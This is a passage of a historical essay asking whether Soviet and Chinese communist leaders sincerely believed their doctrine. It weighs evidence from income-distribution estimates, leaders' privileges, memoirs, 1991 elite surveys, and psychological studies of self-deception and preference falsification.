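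Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to oligarchs*, estimated how Russian incomes were distributed over more than a century.

| Period | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 45–50% | Just under 20% |
| Soviet period | 20–25% | 4–5%, and nearly 6% at the end of Stalin's rule |
| Since the mid-1990s | 45–50% | Mostly 20–25% |

The estimate for 1905 relies on officials' projections for a tax that the tsar never introduced, and critics think the recent figures are too high. The fall in inequality after 1917 is still far too large to be an error. Inequality rose again under Stalin and declined from 1956 to 1980.

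These are money incomes, and Novokmet and colleagues say they have no way to measure privileges such as special shops. As a rough illustration, if the top 1% received 4.5% of all income and privileges doubled their real incomes, their share would rise to 9 parts in 104.5, or about 8.6%. That is still less than half of the share in 1905.

But the top 1% of Soviet adults was roughly a million people, and the Politburo had perhaps fifteen members. All fifteen could have lived in great luxury without visibly changing the estimates, which are therefore evidence about what the leaders did to the country and not about how they lived.

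The low Soviet shares are some evidence that the leaders believed in the goal. Rulers who only wanted to enrich themselves could have kept private property and taken the best of it, as many dictators have. But a cynical ruler would also have had a reason to abolish private fortunes, because rich people can pay for newspapers, lawyers and rival parties.

### Mao's villas and Mao's meat

Mao lived in part of the old imperial grounds in Beijing, slept on a wooden bed and wore his clothes until they were full of patches. He could also use dozens of villas around the country. One of them, at Dripping Water Cave near his birthplace in Hunan, was built between 1960 and 1962, during and just after the famine. According to Chinese accounts, he had asked for a thatched hut to retire to, but provincial officials built him a guarded compound. He spent eleven days there in 1966. A special farm outside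 Beijing supplied the leaders' food, and staff tested it for poison.

Mao's salary was cut to about 400 yuan a month around 1960, when an ordinary urban worker earned about 50. The state printed his works in enormous numbers, and his royalties came to well over a million yuan, or more than a thousand years of a worker's wages. The party's staff looked after the money, and Mao drew on it for gifts to relatives, old friends and employees.

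In 1960 Mao gave up meat, for about seven months according to official accounts. He could still eat fish and eggs, so this was no great hardship, and it did nothing to feed anyone else. But he would hardly have done this if he had still believed the reports that the communes were overflowing with food. It also fits the shock he showed that autumn at the news from Xinyang. It suggests that he felt he ought to share other people's suffering, although he might have done it so that his staff would talk about it.

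Much of what Western readers know about Mao's habits comes from *The Private Life of Chairman Mao* (1994), a memoir by his doctor, Li Zhisui. Li described a ruler who lived like an emperor, slept with one young woman after another and was indifferent to suffering. There is good reason to read the memoir cautiously, because Li burned his diaries in 1966 for fear of the Red Guards and rebuilt the story from memory more than a decade later. He also wrote it in America after his wife's death, when he had come to hate Mao.

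Mao's secretary Lin Ke, his earlier doctor Xu Tao and his head nurse Wu Xujun published a book in reply. They argued that Li became Mao's personal doctor only in 1957, about three years later than he claimed, and so could not have witnessed some of the scenes he described. They were defending Mao's reputation, and their own careers had depended on him. The political scientist Frederick Teiwes, who had no such loyalty, thought Li knew little about high politics and had filled the gaps from published sources.

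Li is most reliable about things a doctor would see every day, such as how Mao slept and what he ate, and least reliable about what leaders said to each other in meetings. His account of the meat is especially credible because he disliked Mao and had no reason to invent a detail in Mao's favour, and because Mao's defenders tell the same story.

### Reading comfort and plainness

Stalin lived with narrow corridors and low doors, which would have suited a believer in equality, but also a man whose only passion was power, as his former secretary described him. Plain living can also benefit a leader, since he gives up little and the public admires it.

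Lenin's refusals of money are better evidence of what he believed than Stalin's furniture is of what Stalin believed. Lenin could have kept the money, and he turned it down in notes to a subordinate about matters that few people would ever have heard of. The refusals suggest that he took his own rule about officials' pay seriously. They do not show that he meant to let voters dismiss those officials, and he had already closed the Constituent Assembly by May 1918.

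Luxury is equally ambiguous evidence of what a leader believed. If a hungry food commissar makes a mistake, thousands of people may go without bread, so a sincere egalitarian could decide to feed him well. Marx expected unequal pay to continue in the first stage of communist society, and Stalin attacked equal wages in 1931, arguing that they gave workers no reason to learn a skill. A believer could accept these inequalities and still expect equality later.

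The argument that officials needed privileges to do their work would justify Tsiurupa's dinners and a car to take him to meetings, but not hunting trips, feathered hats or a Cadillac. An official who took these too was either pleasing himself or had deceived himself into thinking he needed everything he enjoyed, which is easy to do. Still, many people sincerely hold ideals they fail to live up to, so Brezhnev's cars do not prove that he doubted the doctrine, although he reportedly did.

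Leaders' privileges are better evidence of whether they intended to give up power. A Soviet leader's dacha, car and pass to the closed shop came with his post, and he lost them when he lost it. That gave him a strong personal reason to decide that it was too early for the state to wither away. Comfort could also leave a leader less aware of the facts, because someone whose food came from a special farm never found the shops empty.

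### The drawn curtain

On the night of 30 September 1921, while people were starving along the Volga, a cadet named Krylov was on guard duty in the Kremlin. He saw men and women through a lighted window, sitting down to roast meat, white pies, melons and wine. He reported it to his superiors. A political officer told him there was nothing special about it. The Kremlin's deputy commandant looked and walked away without a word, and soon afterwards somebody inside drew the curtain.

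In *We must put an end to such episodes, and especially in the Kremlin*, Bondarev and Rudaya (2023) publish Krylov's letter of complaint and connect it with a joke from the famine years. In the joke, Lenin hears that some old comrades have been holding drunken parties and that a passer-by saw them through the window. He is furious that old revolutionaries and conspirators didn't think to draw the curtains.

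If leaders thought that their work entitled them to better food, they could have said so, as Lenin did about the experts' pay. Hiding the food suggests that they did not expect other people to accept the argument. It is weaker evidence that they did not accept it themselves, because a sincere believer might also hide his privileges out of shame. Lenin's decision of December 1919 to give special rations to 500 scientists and specialists was top secret too, although most of the recipients were not communists. He was probably afraid of how hungry workers would react.

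Secrecy is therefore good evidence that leaders deceived the public about how they lived, but poor evidence about whether they believed in the goal. It also helped the privileges grow, since people could not object to what they did not know about. By the end of Soviet rule people knew a good deal about the privileges, and Time reported that those involving food caused the deepest anger. It also reported that the Central Committee had voted to give up some of its perks but recommended transferring them to holders of government posts, most of whom were also committee members.

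### Prison and exile

The strongest evidence that the leaders believed their promises comes from the years before they had the privileges of power. The tsar's police arrested Lenin in December 1895. He spent fourteen months in prison and three years in Siberia, and lived abroad for most of the years from 1900 to 1917. Dzerzhinsky spent about eleven years in prison, exile and hard labour, and was still in a Moscow prison when the tsar fell. In China, the Nationalists turned on the communists in 1927 and killed thousands of them. Most of the party's members died or left, but Mao stayed. He lost two brothers in the war, and his wife Yang Kaihui was executed in 1930 after refusing to renounce him, though by then he was living with another woman.

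A cynic would have had little reason to choose this life unless he foresaw that it would lead to power. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience of young socialists in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. He was in power ten months later, but he had spent more than twenty years working for a revolution he thought he might never see.

Such hardship suggests that the leaders believed in the goal, or at least hated the old order enough to ruin their lives for it. It is weak evidence that they believed in the method, since Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries went to the same prisons and wanted a different kind of state. It has no bearing on whether Stalin believed a police report in 1937 or Mao a harvest figure in 1958. Past suffering may even make people less willing to give up power, if they come to feel that the country owes them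 something. The revellers in the joke about Lenin, for example, were comrades who had done the revolution great service.

In China, the men who had fought in the 1930s were still in charge in the 1980s. In the Soviet Union, Stalin had killed most of the Old Bolsheviks by 1939, and most of the officials who replaced them had joined after the party took power. Khrushchev joined in 1918, when the Whites were shooting communists they captured. Brezhnev became a full member in 1931, when membership was more likely to get a young man a good job and better food.

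## The decline of belief in the Soviet leadership, 1953–1991

When Stalin died in March 1953, Khrushchev was 58, Brezhnev was 46 and Gorbachev had just turned 22. Khrushchev had served in the Red Army during the civil war. Brezhnev had risen through posts that the purges emptied, and Gorbachev knew the revolution only from books and family stories. Belief in communism seems to have weakened between Khrushchev and Brezhnev, as one might expect, but Gorbachev's strong belief in it is harder to explain.

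### Khrushchev's targets

Khrushchev's private remarks about the 1961 programme and his earlier behaviour both suggest that he took its targets seriously. In May 1957 he promised that the Soviet Union would overtake America in meat, milk and butter within a few years. He told his audience that economists had said meat would take until 1975, and he made fun of them for it. He would have had little reason to mention their estimate if he had not believed his own promise.

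Khrushchev could also be badly misled. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party leader of Ryazan province, promised to triple the province's meat deliveries in a year. He met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying animals from other provinces. Khrushchev gave him the country's highest civilian honour. Deliveries collapsed in 1960, and Larionov died that autumn, apparently by suicide. Khrushchev still went ahead with the party programme in 1961, so he either thought Ryazan was an exception or did not want to think about it.

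The party rules of 1961 are better evidence about whether Khrushchev meant to share power. They required the party to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and of its Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, at every regular election. Presidium members could normally serve only three terms in a row. The rules made an exception for leaders of special authority, which Khrushchev could have used, and they gave no power to anyone outside the party. But they threatened the jobs of the officials he depended on. Those officials removed him in 1964 and dropped the replacement requirement in 1966.

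In retirement Khrushchev dictated his memoirs, and he continued after a member of the leadership ordered him to stop. He blamed Stalin for much but still defended communism. He wanted to justify his own career, but he no longer had an office to protect. He probably believed in communism's goal until he died.

### Brezhnev and the tale for the public

Khrushchev's successors stopped setting dates for achieving communism. From 1967 Brezhnev said that the country had already reached "developed socialism", a stage that would last a long time, so the leaders did not have to explain what had happened to the promise for 1980.

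Brezhnev had never been much of a revolutionary, and such a man could rise far in the party without thinking about communism at all. The historian Susanne Schattenberg's biography *Brezhnev* describes a family that hoped to advance through education. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, she found that the young Brezhnev was "not an enthusiastic Bolshevik" and stayed away from the party's quarrels in the 1920s. *Big Boss in Fast Cars*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that his later power rested on old friends from Ukraine whom he brought to Moscow.

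The most quoted evidence that Leonid Brezhnev did not believe in communism comes from a memoir that his niece, Luba Brezhneva, published in America in 1995. She wrote that Brezhnev had told her father, his brother Yakov, that communism was a tale for the public. He supposedly said that the people had lost their church and their tsar and needed something to believe in.

This story calls for caution because Brezhneva was repeating a private conversation between two other people, decades later, when few readers would have been surprised by it. She also had a grievance, since the KGB pursued her after she began an affair with an East German colonel, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The World I Left Behind*. Publishers Weekly's *The World I Left Behind* notes her claim that her uncle and her father, Yakov, masterminded Khrushchev's removal, which gives Yakov a much larger part than historians do.

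The remark his niece reported fits what other people remembered. Brezhnev's speechwriters recalled that he crossed out quotations from Marx because nobody would believe he had read him. That shows modesty about theory, but many sincere believers have never read the theory behind their beliefs. Without the niece's story, we would have good grounds to call Brezhnev indifferent to doctrine, but not a fraud.

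The Politburo's decisions are similarly hard to interpret. In *Kotkin on China*, an interview with Schneider, Kotkin recalled that when the Czechoslovak communists relaxed censorship in 1968, Brezhnev told his colleagues that "Reform is counterrevolution". Soviet tanks ended the reforms that August. The reforms would have alarmed both a sincere communist and a leader who only wanted to keep his office. But in December 1981, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging the Polish communists, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that the Soviet Union should not send troops even if Solidarity took control. He was more worried about Western sanctions. It is difficult to imagine Lenin's colleagues accepting the loss of a socialist country so calmly, although the leaders in 1981 also had a war in Afghanistan to pay for.

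Soviet leaders in the 1980s could still be passionate about the past. In July 1984 the Politburo discussed its decision to readmit Molotov, who was 94, to the party. Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, said that no enemy had done the country as much harm as Khrushchev had by attacking Stalin, and some members wanted to change Volgograd's name back to Stalingrad. These old men cared deeply about the state they had served and the war they had won, but they had much less to say about the classless society.

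### Repeating the formulas

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, argued in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2006) that asking whether Soviet people believed the official language may be the wrong way to understand it. While Stalin lived, he could correct how the party talked about its doctrine. After his death nobody had that authority, and the safest way to write a speech was to copy phrases from earlier ones. The language became increasingly rigid, and people paid less and less attention to what it meant.

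In a hypothetical meeting of the Young Communist League at a research institute around 1980, the secretary reads out a resolution on some international question and asks who is in favour. Everyone raises a hand, including a woman who has been reading a novel under the table. Nobody in the room takes her vote as a statement of what she thinks, so she is not lying. Her vote lets the meeting end, keeps her in good standing and helps the secretary, who can then spend his time organizing a concert.

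Yurchak did not think such people were simply cynics. Many of them found the resolutions tedious but valued equality, education and unselfish work, which they thought of as socialist values. Bill Keller, a correspondent in Moscow in the 1980s, had a harsher impression. He told Kotkin in a conversation for the Open Society Foundations that most of the people he met who professed to be devout communists were "completely cynical about it". They were talking to an American journalist when the system was losing its prestige, so some may have exaggerated their detachment. Yurchak's interviews have a similar weakness, because he did most of them after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

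Neither man was describing the Politburo, but its members had spent their lives in the same kind of meetings, so their speeches are even weaker evidence of belief than Lenin's. A leader of Brezhnev's generation could use the formulas without ever having to decide whether he believed them.

### What the elite wanted by 1991

Few surveys of what Soviet officials believed exist from before the last years. In *Soviet Elite Views*, a report for the US government, Dobson and Grant (1986) described the attitudes of Soviet officials and intellectuals. They could not question these people themselves, so they interviewed 54 Americans and West Europeans who knew them. According to these contacts, most of the elite supported Gorbachev, but people could support him for very different reasons.

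The best-known figures come from Kullberg (1994), *The ideological roots of elite political conflict in post-Soviet Russia*, which studied members of Moscow's elite in June 1991. The economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir later made her results famous. The researchers classified people's views from long discussions rather than a single question. More than three-quarters favoured capitalism.

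The wider public had very different views. The economist Vladimir Popov reproduces two polls in *Why the Soviet Socialism Collapsed?* (2025), a review of a book by the Chinese scholar Lu Aiguo. *Declining support for Yeltsin's project*, in the socialist newspaper Green Left, gives a third.

| Date | Respondents | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 1,864 people, including 166 party officials | 51% loyal to socialism, 32% not | Popov |
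| May 1991 | People in European Russia | 54% for socialism, 23% for the Swedish model, under 20% for fairly unregulated capitalism | Popov |
| June 1991 | General public | 59.5% for some kind of socialism, 25.4% against | Green Left |
| June 1991 | 73 members of the Moscow elite | 76.7% for capitalism, 12.3% for democratic socialism, 9.6% for communism or nationalism | Kullberg |

The contrast is striking, but the elite sample was small. Even if Kullberg had drawn 73 people at random, the true figure for capitalism could easily have been ten points higher or lower. Moscow was also unusual. Green Left's *Soviet polls reveal changing moods* put it "well to the right of the mainstream" of Soviet politics. By June 1991 the economy was collapsing and opinions were changing quickly, so the survey cannot show what the same officials believed in 1980.

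The word "socialism" also meant different things to different people. Duch (1993) analysed a May 1990 survey and found that the free-market attitudes then developing were closer to social democracy than to unrestrained capitalism. Many people who told pollsters they supported socialism may have wanted secure jobs, cheap housing and full shops.

Kotz and Weir argue that the party elite abandoned the system because capitalism offered them more. Hahn similarly describes a revolution from above, in which opportunistic officials followed Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic, and took over the state's resources. Lu goes further and claims that the top leaders planned to restore capitalism and hid this from the public.

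Popov uses an invented story about two Soviet ministers to illustrate how the elite could have lost its faith. The first visits Honduras in 1964 and sees his host's mansion, limousines and yacht. He is not especially jealous, because Hondurans live to 50 on average and Soviet citizens to 70, and his country is catching up with the West. His successor makes the same trip in 1984. Hondurans now live to 65, Soviet life expectancy has stopped rising, and the Soviet Union is no longer catching up with the West. He decides that socialism may be progressive but that he would live better without it.

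If Popov is right, the first minister was sincere. He accepted a modest life because he believed the reports of success, and his successor stopped believing in the goal when the reports got worse. This explanation is more plausible than the idea that officials had been secretly waiting for capitalism all along, and it fits the speed of the change. However, officials who gave up their principles once these required too much sacrifice cannot have held them very firmly.

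### Gorbachev's Lenin

Gorbachev had more reason than most to distrust the party. The police had arrested both his grandfathers in the 1930s and tortured one of them. He joined the party anyway as a student, and after Khrushchev's speech in 1956 he decided that Stalin had betrayed Lenin. One of his closest friends at Moscow University was Zdeněk Mlynář, who later helped lead the Czechoslovak reforms that Brezhnev crushed.

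Gorbachev still admired Lenin after becoming party leader in March 1985. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev kept Lenin's works on his desk and read passages aloud, comparing Lenin's difficulties with his own. He was drawn above all to the Lenin of 1921, who had admitted a mistake and changed course. If Gorbachev had been using Lenin's name only to reassure conservatives, he would have had little reason to read these passages to Chernyaev, who wanted faster reform.

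Gorbachev partly invented the humane Lenin he admired. A journal of his Central Committee published Lenin's letter on church valuables in 1990, and the archives he controlled held many more such papers, but he did not let them change his opinion much. This looks like self-deception, with the unusual result that a false picture of Lenin encouraged him to give people more freedom.

Chernyaev and two other Gorbachev aides took notes at Politburo meetings and published them in 2006. The notes show Gorbachev defending his reforms in private as a renewal of socialism, much as he did in public. All three aides were his allies, so they may have portrayed him favorably. Chernyaev was less protective of him in his diary. In October 1989, when Gorbachev would not yet admit that communism was ending, Chernyaev wrote that socialism was breaking up as a world system, that this was perhaps for the best,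 and that an ordinary fellow from Stavropol, Gorbachev's home region, had started it.

Gorbachev's beliefs were also changing. He persuaded the party to allow contested elections in 1989, and voters voted out dozens of its senior officials. In early 1990 he gave up the article of the constitution that guaranteed the party's leading role. Brown (2017), in *The Soviet Union*, argues that by 1989–90, well before the state collapsed, the country no longer had a communist system and Gorbachev had become a social democrat. William Taubman's 2017 biography describes a similar but slower and more hesitant change. Both accounts contradict Lu, because a man carrying out a secret plan would not have needed to change his mind.

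The strongest evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity comes from August 1991. Hardliners held him captive in the Crimea for three days during a failed coup that much of the party leadership supported. On his return, he told a press conference that the party could still renew itself and that he remained committed to socialism. Moscow was celebrating Yeltsin, and defending the party was very damaging to Gorbachev politically. He resigned as party leader two days later.

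Gorbachev's willingness to give up power had limits. He took one of a hundred parliamentary seats reserved for the party, and parliament made him president in 1990. As The New York Review of Books pointed out, he had never won a popular election to any office. He seems to have expected the party to keep most of its power by persuading people, perhaps because most people still chose socialism in polls in 1990. He did not see that they could want socialism without wanting his party, whose approval rating soon fell below 10%.

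### How sincere reform undid the system

Kotkin told Schneider that Gorbachev was "true to his beliefs" and destroyed Soviet communism as a result. He argued that a communist party that allows internal debate soon hears from people who want another party. It must then either suppress them and end the reform, or let them continue and lose its monopoly. In his account, the Soviet republics had the right to leave on paper, and only the party's discipline held the federation together. Once Gorbachev had weakened the party, the republics could use their formal rights.

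This explains well why the country broke up along the borders of its republics. Kotkin's claim that communist reform can never stop halfway is harder to test. He cites Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but Soviet troops ended both experiments, so nobody knows how far the reforms would have gone. Brown stresses how much depended on chance in 1985–1991, including the choice of Gorbachev.

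The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse* (2021), puts more weight on Gorbachev's mistakes, especially in economic policy. A 1987 law gave state enterprises control of much of their money without making them compete. Managers moved the money into private businesses and soon abroad. Zubok thinks a more authoritarian reformer might have kept the state together. He and Kotkin agree that Gorbachev did not set out to destroy it.

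### Why he used so little force

In 1989 Gorbachev had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany alone, but he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall rather than use troops to save them. That May, according to Chernyaev's notes, he had told the Politburo that force would not help in the Baltic republics either. He thought socialism was not worth having if it had to be maintained by force. This was a break with Lenin's method, although Gorbachev would not have described it that way.

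Gorbachev's principles did not rule out force completely. In January 1990, after attacks on Armenians in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, he sent in the army, which killed more than a hundred people. A year later troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Gorbachev denied ordering that attack, and historians still disagree about how much he knew. In both cases he drew back afterwards, when a ruler determined to hold the country together would have continued.

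In explaining Gorbachev's reluctance to use force, Taubman emphasizes his character, especially his horror of bloodshed. Zubok, less kindly, sees the reluctance as an inability to make hard decisions. Character cannot be the whole explanation, because the hardliners who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 did not storm the Russian parliament either. They had tanks in the streets, but several commanders stalled, and three young men died during the coup attempt. Few people in that generation of leaders were ready to kill thousands of their own citizens for the system.

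By 1991, some officials also had less to lose. An American Affairs review of Zubok's book reports his suggestion that well-placed officials may have regarded the wealth they were taking as payment for not defending the state by force. In 1990 a Russian columnist described the bargain as letting them retreat "safely and with full pockets". This helps explain why the elite gave in so quietly in 1991, but not why Gorbachev held back in 1989, when he could still have used the army and had no fortune waiting for him. His beliefs and character better explain his restraint that year.

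The leaders who seem to have cared least about communism killed far fewer people than Lenin and Stalin and kept a firm hold on power, while a sincere believer lost it. This was partly because Brezhnev inherited a country in which Stalin had already destroyed every organization that could oppose the party, so a few thousand arrests and some forced stays in psychiatric hospitals were enough to suppress dissent. The men around Brezhnev had also lived through the purges and did not want more of them.

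Khrushchev believed and still ended the mass terror, so he does not fit the pattern. He and Gorbachev shared Stalin's professed goal but had a different idea of how to reach it. The believers seem to have been willing to take risks that a comfortable official would avoid. Stalin endangered his rule by taking the peasants' land, as Gorbachev did by allowing contested elections. Brezhnev wanted a quiet life for himself and his friends, and he avoided such risks.

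### Chinese leaders after Mao

Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, brought back markets and private business but kept the party's monopoly on power. Like Brezhnev, the Chinese leaders postponed the promised equality. In 1987 they announced that China was in the "primary stage" of socialism, which would last at least a hundred years from the 1950s. In June 1989, when demonstrators in Beijing called for democracy, Deng sent in the army, which killed hundreds of people and perhaps many more.

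Many foreigners concluded that the Chinese leaders no longer believed in anything but growth. Geremie Barmé argues in his introduction to China Heritage's *You Can Get Here from There* that the pragmatism of those years was meant as much to preserve the party's dominance as to make the country richer. That is true, but Lenin had combined the same two aims under the NEP without giving up communism. Deng had joined the movement in the 1920s, when that was dangerous, and he may have meant it when he said that China had to get rich before it could become equal.

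Xi Jinping, the party leader since 2012, studied the Soviet collapse closely. In a 2013 speech, which Schneider quotes, he blamed it partly on people who had repudiated Lenin and Stalin. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, argues in *On Xi Jinping* (2024) that Xi is a sincere Marxist whose beliefs shape his policies. A 2009 American diplomatic cable reported the opposite view from a professor who had known Xi when they were young. The professor said that Xi had survived the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of 1966–1976 against supposed enemies in the party, by becoming "redder than red". He thought Xi was driven by ambition rather than ideology. The professor had moved abroad, however, and had known Xi well only in youth.

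Xi's campaign against large private companies does not settle whether he believes in equality. Kotkin pointed out to Schneider that people with a lot of money have a lot of power, so even a purely pragmatic leader would want to rein them in. Kotkin also divides the doctrine into hostility to capitalism and hostility to Western imperialism, and thinks the second never weakened in China. Xi could therefore be a sincere Leninist and a fierce opponent of the West without caring much about equality. He has called for "common prosperity", but he has also warned that generous welfare makes people lazy.

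Joseph Torigian's *The Party's Interests Come First* (2025), a biography of Xi Jinping's father, Xi Zhongxun, helps explain how loyalty could survive in such a family. The Nationalists imprisoned the elder Xi when he was a teenager. In 1935 fellow communists arrested him in a purge and might have killed him if Mao's forces had not arrived. In 1962 the party disgraced him over a novel he had not written, and he did not return to office for sixteen years, some of which he spent in prison. He then helped open southern China to foreign business, and many people remember him as a liberal. Torigian thinks this is too simple, because Xi Zhongxun repeatedly put obedience to the party above his own doubts.

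Officials paraded his son, the young Xi Jinping, before crowds and sent him to a poor village, and one of Xi's half-sisters died during the persecution. Xi applied repeatedly to join the party until it accepted him in 1974. He may have been trying to prove that he belonged to the cause that had punished his family, or he may have seen no other way to rise. In 2018 he had the limit on presidential terms removed from the constitution, so he has at least kept the option of ruling for life.

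## How a ruler can believe and deceive at once

When Xi Jinping kept applying to join the party that had imprisoned his father, he may have believed in its cause and also wanted to rise. People often have both motives. A ruler can believe a doctrine and still deceive others and himself about it in several ordinary ways, but historians who ask whether a leader was sincere or cynical tend to treat evidence for one as evidence against the other.

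### Lying for a cause

A ruler can knowingly lie for something he believes in. In his 1920 speech to the Young Communists, Lenin said that "our morality is entirely subordinated to the interests of the proletariat's class struggle". By that standard, a lie is morally acceptable if it helps the workers win. His secret plan of 1922 to seize church treasures in the name of the starving followed the same rule.

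A believer of this kind knows the truth and chooses not to tell it, so a lie about the treasures is weak evidence about whether he wants a classless society. It does make his promises less reliable, because promises, including the date Lenin gave for communism in the same speech, can also be useful lies.

### Seeing no difference between the cause and oneself

Suny's view is that Stalin identified himself with the revolution, which is different from lying. Suppose that Orlov, the district official from the first section, hears that his deputy wants his job. If Orlov thinks the deputy would do the job just as well, he has to choose knowingly between his career and the good of the district. If he is convinced that only he can keep the kulaks from taking over, denouncing the deputy seems to serve both. He may sacrifice his health and his evenings for thirty years without ever asking whether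 the cause would be better off without him.

Dictators are especially prone to this because their newspapers credit them with every success. Artyom Sergeev, whom Stalin raised, recalled Stalin scolding his son Vasily for exploiting the family name. Stalin supposedly said that he himself was not Stalin either, because Stalin was Soviet power. The story is a late recollection, and Stalin could have said the same thing if he saw his cult as a useful fiction. Better evidence comes from cases where the ruler's interests visibly conflicted with the cause's, as when Stalin did not seek foreign grain in 1933.

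### Demanding more proof of bad news

Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for thinking that leans towards the conclusion a person wants. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test themselves for a made-up enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a strip of paper. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant they were ill waited longer for it to change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than those who thought it meant they were healthy. They wanted more proof of the result they disliked, but they were not lying to anyone.

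A modest bias of this kind can badly mislead a ruler. Suppose the harvest has failed and Orlov sends out inspectors, each of whom has an 80% chance of reporting correctly. He believes good news from a single inspector but accepts bad news only when three inspectors in a row report it. The chance that all three report a failure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. So almost half the time he will conclude that the harvest was good, and he can truthfully say that he checked.

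The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. A ruler has an advantage because he can order his officials to find those reasons.

### Convincing oneself first

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that humans evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A person who knows he is lying may give himself away, and keeping up the lie takes mental effort. Somebody who believes what he says avoids both problems, and others may punish him less if they find out it was false.

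*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017) tested this idea on 288 people, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn 15 euros by persuading another participant, face to face, that they had come in the top two. Everyone privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, with a prize for accuracy. Those who knew they would be trying to persuade someone gave an average estimate of 62.0%, and the others 57.8%, although the true average was 50%. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it was slightly larger when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 people.

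The researchers also gave the participants partly random feedback on their scores. Those who happened to get favorable feedback became more confident, and the people they met rated them about six points higher. The results were unclear when the people they met had taken a short course in spotting lies.

People may also convince themselves by choosing what to look at. Soldà (2020) found that participants who expected to persuade others favoured good news when searching for information about their own performance. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, reported a similar bias.

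*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) provides the best evidence from outside the laboratory, a survey of 473 competitive debaters from 58 countries. The organizers assigned sides at random and gave the debaters fifteen minutes to prepare. Even before the debate began, they were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side. This bias persisted after they had spent an hour hearing the other side, and raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros did not remove it. The survey was private and paid them to be accurate, so debaters who were only pretending would have had good reason to stop. However, the effect was only about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies, and there was little sign of it when debaters divided money between charities.

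Critics accept that people persuade themselves but doubt that this is self-deception. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that self-deception requires both an accurate and an inaccurate representation in the same mind, whereas an overconfident person may simply be wrong. Hugo Mercier calls the concept misleading in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*. Zhang and Rand (2024) raised the same doubt about the experiments in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, and a 2025 paper is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. A debater who has spent fifteen minutes collecting arguments for one side knows more arguments for that side, and may just forget to allow for the imbalance. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this explained part of the debaters' self-persuasion.

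The critics are probably right that many of these people had no hidden accurate belief. But a ruler who has heard only his own side's arguments can do just as much harm as one who hides the truth from himself. He also repeats those arguments for decades and can imprison anyone who makes the opposing case, so the effect on him could be much larger than the few percentage points in the experiments, though no experiment has measured how much larger.

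### When nobody says what he thinks

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for hiding what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. In a committee of ten who all privately doubt the harvest figures, one member might be willing to speak up first, another only after one colleague has spoken, another only after two, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other nine. All ten would eventually speak. But if the boldest member were slightly more timid and also waited for somebody else to go first, nobody would speak, and an outsider would conclude that all ten believed the figures.

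Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why the fall of the Eastern European governments in 1989 surprised nearly everyone. It also suggests another reading of the Moscow elite's support for capitalism in June 1991. Some may have changed their minds recently, while others may have had doubts for years and only then thought it safe to say so.

A ruler who punishes the first critic is likely to end up with a silent committee, as Mao did after Lushan. He may then take his subordinates' feigned agreement as confirmation, which strengthens his sincere but mistaken belief. Kuran also argued that when people hide their doubts, their private opinions eventually change, because they no longer hear objections.

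### People who worked at believing

In *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of the new steel city of Magnitogorsk, Kotkin described people learning to "speak Bolshevik". Krylova explains in *Soviet Modernity* (2014) that this everyday practice included behaviour, dress and thought as well as speech. A worker who wanted a better flat had to present himself as a builder of socialism, whatever he privately thought. But Kotkin also believed that the official truth gave people something to strive for. According to The New York Review of Books, he described their life as "a split existence: sometimes in one truth, sometimes in the other".

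Krylova objects that Kotkin treats Bolshevik as the only language Soviet people had. She finds that by the mid-1930s they could also talk about individuality and personal life in socialist terms. If she is right, a person who stopped speaking Bolshevik may still have believed in socialism.

Jochen Hellbeck studied diaries from the Stalin years and found people who had to work to believe. Zinaida Denisevskaya, who worked at an agricultural research station, supported collectivization although she saw its horrors firsthand. When the police shot 48 people accused of sabotaging the food supply, she recorded her disgust at their crimes. When the police then arrested some of her colleagues, she struggled to believe the charges and wrote, "I'm forcing myself to overlook petty details."

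Leonid Potemkin, a geology student from a poor family, kept an exultant diary in the 1930s and rose to be a deputy minister in the Russian republic. As an old man, he agreed with Hellbeck that nobody should read the diary as a factual record, because he had written it to mobilize himself. He recalls in *The Last Soviet Dreamer* (Hellbeck, 2009) that he doubted for years that there could be so many enemies of the people. When the public turned against Soviet power under Gorbachev, he took this as evidence that there had been plenty of enemies after all and that Stalin had imprisoned too few.

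The obvious objection is that the diarists also wrote under threat, because the police might read their diaries. Fitzpatrick thinks diarists of the period were mostly presenting themselves as good Soviet citizens. Many diaries have also disappeared. Schlögel's *'Life has been reborn'* recounts that in the late 1930s the writer Yuri Tynianov looked out of a Leningrad window at air full of fine ash and said that thousands of people burned their diaries every night. Edele adds that Hellbeck gave little space to diarists who did not fit his argument, such as Nina Lugovskaya, a schoolgirl who daydreamed of killing Stalin, and Ignat Frolov, a peasant who wrote about potatoes and the "godless communists".

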